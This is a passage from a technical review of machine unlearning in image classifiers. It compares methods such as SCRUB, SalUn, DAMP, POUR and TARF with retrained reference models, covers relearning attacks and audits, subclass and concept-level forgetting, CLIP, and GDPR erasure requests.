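| Gradient ascent | 93.1% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| ℓ1-sparsity | 94.9% | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| SCRUB | 95.4% | −0.06 | 0.52 |
| Retraining | 95.6% | 0 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, all of these models mislabelled at least 99.9% of the forgotten images, and most had nearly the same test accuracy, but their IDI values cover almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Low forget accuracy therefore does not show how much information about the class remains in the network. It does not always hide a failure, however, since SCRUB closely matched the reference on CIFAR-10.

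A value below zero means that the layers separate the forgotten class less well than the reference does, which may only be a sign of damage. An untrained network with random weights scored −1.28. The index also measures what share of the excess remains, not how large that excess is, so a high value matters less when the original and retrained models barely differ.

### Similar features and related tasks

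*Are We Truly Forgetting?* examines the features as a whole, at a larger scale. The experiments start from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and remove 100 of its 1,000 classes, chosen at random. One measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which tabulates how similar the features of every pair of images are in each of two models, then compares the two tables. The result is 100% if the tables agree up to scale, so rotating a model's features or scaling them all by the same factor doesn't change it.

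The other measure is how well the features work on a different task. Each test image from another dataset gets the label most common among the images with the closest features. The datasets include Office-Home (everyday objects) and CUB (bird species).

| Model | Forget accuracy | CKA with retrained reference, Office-Home | Accuracy on bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1% | 89.8% | 43.4% |
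| Retrained reference | 0% | 100% | 36.9% |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0% | 91.6% | 43.3% |
| DUCK | 0.9% | 90.7% | 39.0% |
| SCRUB | 1.1% | 68.9% | 42.2% |
| SalUn | 9.3% | 9.7% | 8.0% |

Pseudo-labelling gives forgotten images substitute labels from the kept classes, and DUCK moves their features towards the centre of another class. Pseudo-labelling scored among the best of the tested methods on the output measures, but on bird species its features performed the same as the original model's and six points better than the retrained reference model's.

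The paper's main result is that every unlearned model had features more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. This is less surprising given how closely the original and retrained models already resembled each other. On Office-Home, the original model scored 89.8% for similarity to the retrained one. Of the eight specialised methods tested, only pseudo-labelling and DUCK beat that figure, by less than two points. The others produced models further from the retrained model than the original was. SalUn wrecked the features, and its accuracy on the kept classes fell to 19%.

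When classes are removed at random, similar classes usually remain in ImageNet, so the retrained model still learns the features they share. The paper therefore adds a harder test that removes the 100 classes most similar to those in the related task, which forces the retrained model to differ more from the original. As the number of removed classes grew from 100 to 300, pseudo-labelling's output scores hardly changed, but its features matched the reference less and less. CKA compares whole sets of features, so it cannot show whether the remaining similarity concerns the forgotten classes or general skills such as recognising fur and wheels. The harder test only partly resolves this uncertainty.

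### Bringing the class back

Recovery tests ask more directly what someone could do with the features that remain. Golatkar and colleagues already used relearning time in 2019, but they retrained the whole network. Newer tests change only the head, and there is a simple reason why that can be enough. Suppose someone trains the head for one step on an image x′. The scores of another image x then change by

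−η (φ(x) · φ(x′)) g,

where η is the step size and g is the slope of the loss at x′. The closer the features of the two images, the more x benefits from what the head has just learned about x′. If two automobiles have a product of 0.9 in an unlearned model and 0.3 in the retrained one, a single step on one automobile moves the other's scores three times as far in the unlearned model.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, prove the general result. Two models that give identical outputs on a set of images will continue to do so after every possible one-step update of this kind only if the products φ(x) · φ(x′) are the same in both models for all pairs of images in the set. A model that matches the reference's outputs now may therefore stop matching them after the next small update.

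Ha and colleagues exploit the clustering of forgotten images in their Prototypical Relearning Attack. The attacker averages the features of five photographs of the forgotten class and blends that average into the class's row of the head. Under neural collapse, the row originally pointed in the direction of the class mean, so the attack roughly undoes the misalignment. Ha and colleagues kept only attacks that lowered retain accuracy by no more than one percentage point, so that the owner would be unlikely to notice.

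After the attack, a ResNet-18 made to forget a CIFAR-10 class with SalUn recognised 95.3% of the forgotten training images. The figure was 83.8% for the distillation method of Zhou and colleagues and nearly 100% for Boundary Expand, which moves the forgotten images into a temporary extra class. The retrained reference reached 58.7%, so well over half of the recovery in each case did not require leftover knowledge. When ten CIFAR-100 classes were removed, accuracy recovered to only 31.7% with the method of Zhou and colleagues, below the reference's 44.6%, and to 100% with Boundary Expand.

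The attack matters most for faces, because five photographs of a person are easy to find on social media and the attacker may be the company that promised to forget that person. Ha and colleagues mapped which parts of a face the model relied on, and found that after the attack on Zhou and colleagues' method, the model again relied on the eyes, nose and mouth. Earlier relearning attacks, which fine-tuned the model on a few images, had mostly failed on these classifiers, so a failed attack is weak evidence that no knowledge of the class remains in the network.

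Dehghani and colleagues objected that an attack with real photographs may teach the class instead of finding it. Their audit uses no images at all. It updates the head with artificial feature vectors, given only the unlearned model and the identity of the forgotten class, and then checks the result on real test images. The Relearning Score combines two quantities: the rise in forget accuracy, R_f, and one minus any fall in retain accuracy, R_r:

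RS = 2 R_f R_r / (R_f + R_r).

If forget accuracy rises from 0% to 50% while retain accuracy falls by four points, R_f is 0.50, R_r is 0.96 and RS is about 0.66. RS is high only if the model regains accuracy on the forgotten class without losing much on the other classes.

A high score alone could still come from borrowed features. Dehghani and colleagues therefore run the same audit on a model retrained without the same class and subtract its score:

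ΔRS = RS of the unlearned model − RS of the retrained reference.

The reference model was never trained on the class and receives the same update, so its score shows how much recovery is possible without prior exposure. If the unlearned model scores clearly higher, that is evidence that it retains information about the class. If the two scores are nearly equal, a model never trained on the class can learn it about as well from the same update, whatever the raw score.

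The study tests ten methods on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and on ten classes each from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The next table shows average forget accuracy for ResNet-18 after the audit and, in the last column, after the attack with five photographs.

| Model | Audit, CIFAR-10 | Audit, CIFAR-100 | Audit, TinyImageNet | Five photographs, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% | 4.2% |
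| Fine-tuning | 32.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% | 47.6% |
| Negative Gradient Plus | 23.1% | 69.3% | 30.6% | 37.0% |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% | 59.2% |
| SalUn | 80.9% | 35.7% | 22.8% | 57.8% |
| Method of Zhou and colleagues | 95.2% | 61.4% | 33.8% | 48.4% |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% | 86.2% |

On CIFAR-10, SalUn, Bad Teacher and the method of Zhou and colleagues are 48 to 64 points above the reference, while fine-tuning and SCRUB are level with it. But on CIFAR-100, SalUn is below the reference and SCRUB is far above it.

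Dehghani and colleagues report the largest ΔRS among the classes to capture the worst case. This maximum is positive for every method on every dataset, ranging from 0.02 to 0.77. But the largest of ten differences will often be positive even for a method that is no worse than retraining on average. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, for example, has a maximum of 0.18 although its average recovery is slightly below the reference's. The average is therefore a safer guide to a method, while the maximum is more useful to someone concerned about one particular class.

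The two TinyImageNet columns differ sharply. SalUn is 17 points below the reference in the audit without images and 54 points above it in the attack with photographs. Artificial vectors may fail to recover what five real images can. An excess in either test is a warning, but the absence of one rules out only the kind of recovery that test measures.

### When the reference has seen the class before

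Subtracting the reference works only if the reference never saw the class. Many classifiers used in practice start from a network that someone else trained on a huge general collection. "Retraining" then means returning to that network and repeating the last stage of training without the forgotten data.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested such models. They took a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection with thousands of categories, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of a layer as a combination of a few entries from a long list of features. This let them identify entries that were active mainly for one class, such as birds. For each such entry j, they replaced the unlearned model's value with

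h_unlearned[j] + 10 × (h_original[j] − h_unlearned[j]),

and let the remaining layers finish the job. If the model now answers "bird", Jang and colleagues count the class as suppressed and not deleted.

Most of the 12 methods failed on birds, and so did repeating the last stage of training without them. The retrained model's accuracy on birds rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6%, depending on the layer. For gas pumps in ImageNette, accuracy reached 43.4% in the eighth layer and 99.0% in the tenth. Jang and colleagues conclude that the starting network already had robust features for these classes, which retraining the last stage did not remove.

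That conclusion is plausible, since ImageNet-21K includes birds. But the test is weaker evidence for it than it looks from the numbers, because it puts the original model's features back in and pushes them ten times as far as a plain replacement would. It shows that later layers can still respond to those features, but it doesn't show that the unlearned model computes them itself. The retrained model had no bird photographs in the last stage to learn the label "bird" from, so the strong push probably accounts for part of the result. A network trained from random weights without birds would have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison did not include one.

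EU-K, which resets some layers and retrains them, came out best, with 0% recovery everywhere, but it illustrates the same problem. Its later layers may just have stopped responding to the old features. When Jeon and colleagues measured information directly in a ResNet-18, the version that reset five layers still had an IDI of 0.53, while the one that reset ten had −0.35. Bad Teacher also looks good in this test, with at most 0.6% recovery for birds, but it was the most recoverable method in the CIFAR-10 audit, which used a different network.

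Still, the finding means that having no excess doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. If the starting network had already learned about birds, a method can match the retrained reference perfectly and still leave a lot of information about birds in the model.

### Methods that change the features

If hiding a class in the head is the problem, the obvious remedy is to make unlearning act on the features. DAMP, short for Depth-Aware Modulation by Projection, does so at several depths without any further training. At each stage it computes the average features of every class. Let R be the matrix whose columns are the averages of the kept classes, and μ_f the average of the forgotten one. DAMP finds the part of μ_f that no combination of the kept averages can reproduce:

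d = μ_f − R R⁺ μ_f,

where R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R. It scales d to length one, giving a direction q, and changes the weights W of the next layer to

W′ = W (I − α q qᵀ).

The next layer then responds less to anything along q, and with α = 1 it doesn't respond to that direction at all. DAMP sets α lower in early layers, which detect edges and textures needed to recognize every class, and higher in later layers, especially where a probe can easily separate the forgotten class from the others.

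Suppose a stage has three features, with averages of (1, 0, 0) for trucks, (0, 1, 0) for ships and (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) for automobiles. A combination of the truck and ship averages gives the first two numbers for automobiles, so d is (0, 0, 0.4) and q is (0, 0, 1). After a full edit, the next layer receives (0.6, 0.3, 0) for the average automobile, which is something between a truck and a ship. A network retrained without automobiles represents them in much the same way.

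In this example, DAMP keeps whatever automobiles share with trucks, which is right if the goal is to match retraining but not if the goal is to remove the ability. DAMP also removes only one direction per forgotten class at each stage, based on the average, so differences among automobiles may still identify them. The results on CIFAR, MNIST and TinyImageNet are encouraging, because DAMP leaves less trace of the forgotten class in deep layers without changing the head's constants. The paper claims only that DAMP resembles retraining more closely than "some of the prior methods".

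Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, start from neural collapse. If a network has collapsed, the row w of the forgotten class points along the class's mean, and the projection

P = I − w wᵀ / ‖w‖²

removes exactly that direction from the features. Le and colleagues prove that the kept classes remain evenly spread. With four classes, for example, the means form a tetrahedron, and flattening it along one corner leaves the other three as an equilateral triangle. Under further assumptions, including equally sized, round clusters, the resulting classifier is the best possible one for the kept classes.

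The simple version, POUR-P, applies P after the feature extractor and leaves the extractor unchanged. Like ESC, it protects only against people who cannot access the features before projection. POUR-D trains the extractor on the forgotten images until its features match the projected ones. Le and colleagues report that POUR did better than earlier methods in both the outputs and the features on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and PathMNIST, a set of tissue images.

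POUR is called "optimal" for its effect on the kept classes, not for how closely it matches retraining. In the ideal case, it moves every forgotten image to the centre of the feature space, where all the remaining labels are equally likely. A retrained network favours classes that resemble the forgotten one, so a perfect POUR model could be easy to tell apart from a retrained one.

Part of the evidence for POUR also depends on which model serves as the reference. In the version of its Representation Unlearning Score used when no retrained model is available, the forgetting score is higher when CKA with the original model on the forgotten images is lower. In the random ImageNet removals, the original and retrained models had a CKA of 88%. If they were as similar on the forgotten images alone, a perfectly retrained model would score only 0.12 out of 1 for forgetting.

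COLA, a method from Jeon and colleagues, first packs the features of each kept class tightly together, so that the forgotten images fall into those clusters, and then trains the whole model on the retain set. Its IDI was 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.04 on ImageNet, nearly the same as retraining. On CIFAR-10 it took about five minutes, while retraining took two and a half hours. COLA came closest to retraining of the methods they compared, although they designed both COLA and IDI.

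Spotter, the defence by Ha and colleagues, scatters the features of the forgotten class so that averaging them over five photographs no longer gives a useful result. It cut recovery to 0.24% on CIFAR-10 and 3.0% on CIFAR-100, compared with 58.7% and 44.6% for the retrained references. Tying the head to the class means had a similar effect when Gao and colleagues combined it with UNSIR. A probe then recovered only 31.2% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, compared with 77.4% after retraining. With random relabelling, the probe still recovered 85.7%, so tying the head does not reliably remove the forgotten class's features.

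In *One-Point Contraction*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) say openly that they do not aim to match the retrained reference. They found that for 14 earlier methods, a single linear map could turn an unlearned model's features back into the original model's and restore forget accuracy to within 5 to 15% of its old level. Their own method shrinks all forgotten features towards one point so that no such map can separate them again, and it was the only method in their benchmark to pass this test. Spotter and One-Point Contraction suit someone who wants an ability removed, but the same figures that make them look strong for that purpose put them well below the retrained reference.

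Removing features may not be enough to match a retrained network. Dolgova and colleagues constructed a small example in which a network can learn either an easy shortcut or a more complex pattern. In the full dataset, the examples to be forgotten cancel out the complex pattern, so the network learns only the shortcut. Retraining without those examples, even if they were a tiny fraction of the data, produces a network that learns the complex pattern instead. To match it, an unlearning method would have to build a feature that the original network never had. In this example, random relabelling never did so, and gradient ascent could take almost as long as retraining. The forgotten examples were not a class, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't establish that it happens on CIFAR-10.

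One test used the frozen features of a small vision transformer to classify flowers after a fifth of CIFAR-100 had been removed from the model. Accuracy was 89.7% with the original model and 90.3% with one retrained without the removed data, but 80.4% after SalUn and 75.5% after random relabelling. Both methods had changed the features considerably, but not into the ones that retraining would have produced.

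## When the class label and the unwanted concept differ

The fourth premise, that the class label matches the target concept, can fail. Someone may want a classifier to forget only boys, all people, or every nude photograph, and there may be no label that covers exactly that. The standard methods then often remove too little or too much, and a forget accuracy of zero can be the wrong result.

### Three sets of labels

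The usual test does not distinguish between the labels of the supplied examples, the labels the model can output and the target concept. Zhu and colleagues separate them. In their main example, the requester always supplies the CIFAR-100 images of boys and girls. The classifier outputs either the 100 fine labels or the 20 coarse ones. The requester wants to remove either just boys and girls or all people, which also includes babies, men and women.

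| Case | Model's labels | Supplied images | Target concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All matched | 100 fine | Boys and girls | Boys and girls |
| Target mismatch | 100 fine | Boys and girls | All people |
| Model mismatch | 20 coarse | Boys and girls | Boys and girls |
| Data mismatch | 20 coarse | Boys and girls | All people |

"All matched" is ordinary class-level forgetting. In every case, the reference model is retrained without images of the target concept, including any that the requester did not supply.

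The next table gives accuracy on the target concept for a ResNet-18, averaged over several runs. The number in brackets is the distance from the reference in percentage points, averaged over forget accuracy, retain accuracy, test accuracy and the inverted membership score. TARF (TARget-aware Forgetting) is the method Zhu and colleagues propose.

| Case | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | TARF |
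|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All matched | 0% | 0.7% (1.5) | 1.6% (2.9) | 0% (0.6) | 0% (1.2) |
| Target mismatch | 0% | 58.6% (28.9) | 22.1% (9.0) | 59.6% (29.6) | 0.3% (0.4) |
| Model mismatch | 88.2% | 95.5% (6.3) | 8.1% (39.2) | 0% (78.1) | 84.8% (2.4) |
| Data mismatch | 0% | 90.8% (43.3) | 7.0% (2.8) | 0% (36.8) | 0% (1.6) |

In the ordinary class test, all four methods come within three points of the reference, and SCRUB is the closest. In model mismatch, SCRUB is the furthest away, because its accuracy on the kept images falls to 13.6%. Zhu and colleagues took SCRUB's settings from earlier work, so tuning might help, but the ranking on the class test did not predict this failure.

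### A target broader than the supplied images

Fine-tuning trains on all the data the requester did not supply. If the requester wants the network to forget all people, this data includes 1,500 images of babies, men and women with their usual labels, so fine-tuning keeps teaching the network part of what it should forget.

The figure of 58.6% is almost exactly what this would produce. Boys and girls make up two of the five groups. If accuracy on them is 0.7%, as in the matched case, and accuracy on the other three stays at the 96.4% typical of kept images, the average is

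0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 96.4 ≈ 58%.

Fine-tuning therefore made the network forget only the supplied groups. It did even worse with coarse labels, because training on the remaining images reinforced the label "people", and the network kept applying that label to boys and girls too.

Gradient ascent uses only the supplied images, so how far its effect spreads depends on the network's features. Zhu and colleagues measure the spread by how much the loss of each example changes during unlearning:

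I(x, y) = |loss before − loss after|.

Examples whose features are close to those of the supplied images change along with them, an effect the paper calls representation gravity. The features of babies and boys overlap in a network trained with 20 labels because, unlike training with 100 labels, its training doesn't require it to tell them apart.

The published averages show how large the difference is. In the model with fine labels, gradient ascent left accuracy at 22.07% on all people and 1.61% on boys and girls, so accuracy on the other three groups must have been about

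(5 × 22.07 − 2 × 1.61) / 3 ≈ 36%.

The same calculation for the model with coarse labels gives about 6%. This assumes that Zhu and colleagues scored the same unlearned models against both targets. The retain accuracies support that assumption because they give the same two results.

### A target narrower than the label

An accuracy of 6% on babies, men and women is nearly right if the requester wants all people removed, but a serious failure if the requester wants only boys and girls removed, because a model retrained without boys and girls would still recognise the others. Given the same images, gradient ascent is 2.8 points from the reference when the target is all people and 39.2 points when it is only boys and girls.

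Retain accuracy barely shows the problem. It was still 95.0% in model mismatch because only three of the 98 kept groups were damaged.

CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern with automobiles and trucks. Zhu and colleagues grouped the ten classes into five pairs, one of which combines automobiles with trucks. The published averages imply that, after gradient ascent on automobiles alone, accuracy on trucks was about 83% when trucks had their own label and about 13% when they shared a label with automobiles.

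A network can match the retrained reference's forget accuracy and still differ from it in other ways. In model mismatch on CIFAR-100, random relabelling left accuracy on boys and girls at 87.1%, close to the reference's 88.2%. But the membership test classified 98.0% of these images as unused in training, compared with 25.8% for the reference. The relabelled network's confidence on these images was very different from a retrained network's.

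### Searching for the rest of the concept

TARF tries to find related images that the requester did not supply. It begins with gradient ascent on the supplied images alone and records how far accuracy falls on every other class. The classes that fall furthest probably belong to the same concept, so TARF leaves them out of the images it goes on to train on. It then combines gradient ascent on the supplied images with ordinary training on the others, gradually weakens the ascent, and finishes with ordinary training alone. The loss is

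L = −k(t) × (average loss on supplied images) + average of τ(x) × (loss on each other image),

where k(t) shrinks over time and τ(x) is 1 for images to keep and 0 for images that TARF has identified as part of the target. In model mismatch there are no further images to find, and the work consists of separating boys and girls from the other people.

The results are good in all four cases, but TARF relies on information that a real system may lack. In target mismatch, Zhu and colleagues assume that the operator knows the number of missing classes. On CIFAR-100 they also make the ascent ten times as strong in model mismatch as in the other cases, so the operator has to know which case applies. The operator can't tell from the images, because the same photographs of boys and girls accompany all four requests.

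The search also fails for some concepts. CIFAR-100 has separate coarse classes for "aquatic mammals" and "fish", but their members look so alike that the accuracy drops do not reliably distinguish them. TARF shows that a method can handle a mismatch when someone describes it, but finding a concept's boundary from a few examples is harder.

### When zero is the wrong score

Most papers call model mismatch "subclass forgetting". Foster, Fogarty and colleagues tested it on five subclasses in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (2024), using a vision transformer with the 20 coarse labels of CIFAR-100. The table gives the percentage of forgotten images that still received the correct coarse label.

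| Forgotten subclass | Others with the same label | Original | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Selective Synaptic Dampening | Just in Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea | Clouds, forests, mountains, plains | 99.2 | 95.1 | 89.2 | 97.1 | 0 |
| Babies | Boys, girls, men, women | 96.4 | 93.2 | 85.4 | 94.1 | 0 |
| Lamps | Clocks, keyboards, telephones, televisions | 89.6 | 34.5 | 16.9 | 14.6 | 0 |
| Mushrooms | Apples, oranges, pears, sweet peppers | 97.0 | 26.6 | 15.7 | 6.7 | 0 |
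| Rockets | Lawn-mowers, streetcars, tanks, tractors | 94.5 | 22.3 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 0 |

The retrained network was trained without images of babies but still classified 93.2% of babies as "people". It did much worse with rockets, probably because a rocket doesn't look much like a tractor or a lawn-mower. When Foster and colleagues removed the same five categories from a network with all 100 fine labels, the retrained network's accuracy was zero for all five.

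The right score for a subclass therefore depends on what else shares its label. It also depends on the network, since a smaller convolutional network retrained without rockets labelled only 11.5% of them correctly. The paper's main results use rockets, the subclass whose right score is closest to zero, so someone who saw only those results could easily conclude that lower is better.

Just in Time is the method that Foster and colleagues propose. It needs only the model and the images to forget. It adds random noise ξ to each image and trains the network to reduce

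‖f(x) − f(x + ξ)‖ / ‖ξ‖,

so that its output changes less around that image. The reasoning is that a network can infer some examples from others. Removing one black cat from a million should hardly change a classifier of cats and dogs, so a good unlearning method should hardly change it either.

By that reasoning, forgetting babies should have little effect. Instead, Just in Time reduced accuracy on babies to zero and accuracy on the rest of the data from 95.7% to 87.4%. Retraining lowered the latter only to 94.5%. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the method forgets too much on this network and suggest gentler settings. They had tuned it on one subclass and used the same settings for all five. Its accuracy was zero on every subclass, which would be a perfect result by the class-level standard. But those zeros are on average 54 points from the accuracy after retraining, farther than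 the original model, which is 41 points away.

Membership tests need the same care because their results can vary widely between classes. The attack that Foster and colleagues used classified 77.4% of baby images as training data for the retrained network, even though that network had not trained on any of them. The figure for rocket images was only 3.4%.

None of the other 19 labels is right for a baby, so forcing the 93.2% score to zero would mean making the classifier label babies as something else, such as fish or furniture. Someone who wants the ability itself removed might still object that a score this high is not forgetting. But if a classifier has only coarse labels and still recognises people in general, its outputs cannot show that it has forgotten babies.

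### One person in an age classifier

The target may also include only some of the images in each of several labels. For example, if a classifier estimates age from faces, photographs of one person taken over twenty years could belong to three or four age groups, each of which also contains many other people.

Choi and Na (2023), in *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks*, built a dataset for this situation. MUFAC contains more than 13,000 face images collected in South Korea, each labeled with one of eight age groups and a number identifying the person. The model has to forget chosen people and still estimate age as well as before. Choi and Na object that class-level forgetting changes the task by removing a label, and that it makes no sense for a classifier with two classes, which would have only one answer left.

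They report accuracy on people outside the training data and the success rate of a membership attack, which is ideally 50%, but do not use forget accuracy.

| Model | Test accuracy | Accuracy of membership attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.5% | 71.4% |
| Retrained | 48.8% | 54.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 60.6% | 71.3% |
| UNSIR | 59.3% | 69.9% |
| SCRUB | 59.8% | 64.2% |
| Negative Gradient Plus | 56.3% | 59.5% |
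| Gradient ascent | 40.5% | 54.9% |

UNSIR, designed for whole classes, hardly reduced the attack's success even after Choi and Na adapted it to individual people. Gradient ascent matched the retrained model on the attack but lost more test accuracy. Choi and Na suggest that earlier methods may be too closely fitted to class-level benchmarks. That is plausible, though they did not run the same methods on whole classes of the same faces. *Attack and Reset for Unlearning* (2024) adds some support, since masking randomly chosen parameters beat several adapted class-level methods on MUFAC in its experiments.

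The combined score that Choi and Na propose, NoMUS, has a problem of its own. With M for the accuracy of the attack, it is

NoMUS = ½ × test accuracy + ½ × (1 − 2|M − 0.5|).

The other dataset, MUCAC, has 30,000 celebrity photographs labelled for sex, age and smiling. The original model, which has forgotten nobody, scores 0.886 on it, higher than the retrained reference model's 0.863, because the original is more accurate and the attack was weak even before any forgetting.

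The 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, also used an age classifier. Some of the people whose faces were in the training data had asked for deletion, and 1,121 teams submitted methods to remove them. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model retrained without the deleted photographs still gave the correct age group for 85.6% of them. With fine-tuning instead of retraining, the figure was 93.6%.

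The organisers did not rank methods by that difference. For each deleted photograph, they compared the confidence of many unlearned models with that of many retrained ones, 1,024 of each in the fullest version. They then looked for the threshold, or pair of thresholds, that best separated the two groups. If the resulting test wrongly rejects unlearned models at rate a and misses retrained ones at rate b, the photograph's score is approximately

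ε = the larger of ln((1 − a) / b) and ln((1 − b) / a).

If both error rates are 25%, ε is about 1.1. If both are 10%, the models are easier to tell apart, so ε is about 2.2 and the photograph gets a quarter as many points. The final result is the average of the points, lowered if the model has lost accuracy on other data.

Methods with similar forget accuracy often had very different scores on this test. Several of the best entries beat SCRUB, SalUn and random relabelling, although the entrants had developed their methods for this score. The test takes a lot of compute because it requires training far more models than an ordinary deletion would. For deleting a person's photographs, it is a much better guide than forget accuracy, because a model that predicted everyone's age wrong would do well on forget accuracy.

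### A nude figure on a beach

A concept unrelated to the classifier's task can also appear under several labels. Suppose someone wants to remove knowledge of nudity from a classifier that sorts 10,000 photographs into five scenes, with 2,000 photographs in each. Nude people appear in 300 of the photographs: 150 on beaches, 100 in bedrooms and 50 in museums.

Forgetting the class "beach" would delete 2,000 photographs, including 1,850 that contain no nudity, and leave half of the nude ones. Deleting only the 300 nude photographs and retraining would follow the request more closely. But the new classifier would learn from the other 1,850 beach photographs and would still label most of the deleted beach photographs "beach". Those labels would be correct, but they would not show whether the network can recognise nudity.

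This request doesn't fit the four cases of Zhu and colleagues, which assume that one category contains the other. Nudity is neither a kind of beach nor a broader category that includes beaches. Searching for related images would probably select the wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues have a version of TARF that selects individual images instead of classes, but it still relies on features, and features trained to distinguish scenes are likely to place a nude sunbather closer to a clothed one than to a nude figure in a museum.

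A better test would be to train a linear probe for nudity on the unlearned network and compare the result with the same probe on the retrained network. The two results could match, though, because both networks learned about bodies and skin from clothed people.

The request would be easier to state for a classifier with separate yes-or-no labels for "beach" and "nude". The nearest existing test is Choi and Na's MUCAC, which has three such labels for each photograph, although its aim is still to forget people. It also shows the danger of pushing a model towards wrong answers. With only two possible answers, a model that learns to avoid the right one has to give the other. When the task was to classify faces as male or female, gradient ascent on the forgotten people reduced test accuracy from 98.4% to 17.6%. SCRUB also produced 17.6%, which suggests that both models gave every face the same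 label.

### Sketched tigers and real ones

The same category can appear in different media. A studio that supplies frames from a cartoon might want the classifier to forget the character in toys and costumes too, or only in drawings. In *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization*, Ahmed, Ahsan and Zaheer (2026) tested how far forgetting spreads between media. They used 26 categories from DomainNet, a dataset that includes photographs, sketches, clipart and paintings, and removed a category's sketches while keeping its other images.

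The model assigns each image-label pair a number called its energy and chooses the label with the lowest energy. To make the model forget sketched tigers, the method raises the energy of "tiger" for those sketches above that of every other label. The table gives the accuracy after forgetting, first on sketches of the forgotten category and then on images of that category in the other three media.

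| Forgotten sketches | Retrained | Fine-tuning | Gradient ascent | Energy method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers | 80.1% / 96.7% | 87.8% / 97.4% | 0% / 0% | 3.9% / 16.3% |
| Lions | 53.3% / 95.9% | 81.8% / 98.1% | 0% / 0% | 0.6% / 1.5% |
| Scissors | 45.1% / 95.5% | 63.4% / 98.6% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0.8% |

A network retrained without sketched tigers still recognised four out of five sketched tigers, because it had learned what tigers look like from photographs and paintings. Gradient ascent and the energy method stopped the network from recognising tigers in almost every style. They also lowered average accuracy on the other 25 categories from 96.0% to 85.3% and 76.7% respectively. The energy method reduced accuracy most on lions.

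Ahmed and colleagues regard the spread of forgetting to other media as desirable and write that after retraining "the deletion never takes place". This complaint is fair if the target is tigers in every medium. If the target is only the sketches, the retrained model correctly recognises tigers in other media, and the energy method removes far too much. The paper applies both standards, first defining the goal as leaving other tigers unaffected and then counting the loss of those tigers as a success.

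Some of the spread is deliberate, because the energy method includes a term that also pushes down kept images, more strongly the more they resemble the forgotten sketches. The paper argues that forgetting would spread without this term. When the term was removed, the model mislabelled 73.6% of the forgotten sketches instead of 96.1%, and accuracy on the other categories was about five points higher, at 82.8%. Categories that resembled tigers still tended to lose more accuracy, but the paper does not report that run's accuracy on tigers in other media. Gradient ascent is better evidence of unintended spread, since it has no such term and still removed every tiger.

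A simple explanation for that result is that the model has one stored representation of the label "tiger" and receives no information about the medium. Raising that label's energy for sketches can therefore easily raise it for photographs too, just as gradient ascent on images of boys and girls affected everyone else labelled "people".

### Models without a fixed list of classes

CLIP, the model behind many image search systems, has no built-in list of classes. As *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) explains, a user who wants to classify an image supplies the class names, and CLIP picks the one most similar to the image:

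answer = the name c with the highest cos(image, c).

CLIP has no output row to delete, and a user can still type "tiger" or "big striped cat". Forget accuracy also depends on which other names the tester supplies. Suppose a photograph of a tiger has a similarity of 0.28 to "tiger", 0.26 to "lion" and 0.18 to "truck". CLIP typically multiplies similarities by about 100 before converting them into probabilities, so "tiger" has a probability of 88%. If unlearning lowers its similarity to 0.25, its probability falls to 27% and the model predicts "lion". But if the tester removes "lion" from the list, the same model predicts "tiger" with a probability of over 99%.

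The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (2026) describes reports of this pattern, in which a classifier's confidence collapses while CLIP similarity falls only slightly, and recommends reporting both measures. It also describes a stricter version of forget accuracy that checks whether the true name is among the model's top five answers. In the example, "tiger" would still rank second.

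In *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025), most methods struggled to make a large CLIP model forget specific concepts. Gradient ascent methods succeeded but considerably reduced accuracy on other fine-grained concepts. According to the paper, testing CLIP as a classifier still requires a predefined list of names, and a short list affects the results.

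*ICED* (2026) applies subclass forgetting to CLIP. For each of 17 broad categories from ImageNet, the model has to forget one subgroup and keep three others. The experiments also measure accuracy on unrelated datasets, including a food dataset, to check for wider damage. This is a harder test than removing a whole CIFAR-10 class because the model has to keep three subgroups closely related to the one it forgets. However, the tester still chooses the class names, and someone using CLIP for search can type names that weren't tested.

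## What real removal requests ask for

The fifth premise is that the requester has identified all the relevant material and asks for it to be removed all at once. A CIFAR-10 experiment satisfies this premise by construction. In practice, people mostly ask about their own data, and organisations tend to discover harmful material bit by bit, so requests can be incomplete and can keep arriving for years.

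### One person's data under Article 17

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), lets a person have an organisation erase "personal data concerning him or her" without undue delay. A request covers one person's data, however the organisation has labelled it.

The right depends on the circumstances. Agencia Tributaria's *Right of deletion*, a page on the article from Spain's tax authority, gives several grounds for erasure, including that the organisation no longer needs the data for their original purpose, or that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains. The Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, a guide from Ireland's regulator, lists exceptions including freedom of expression, legal obligations and public health. It adds that an organisation must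 take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the request. That duty could matter for image datasets, which many laboratories copy and train on.

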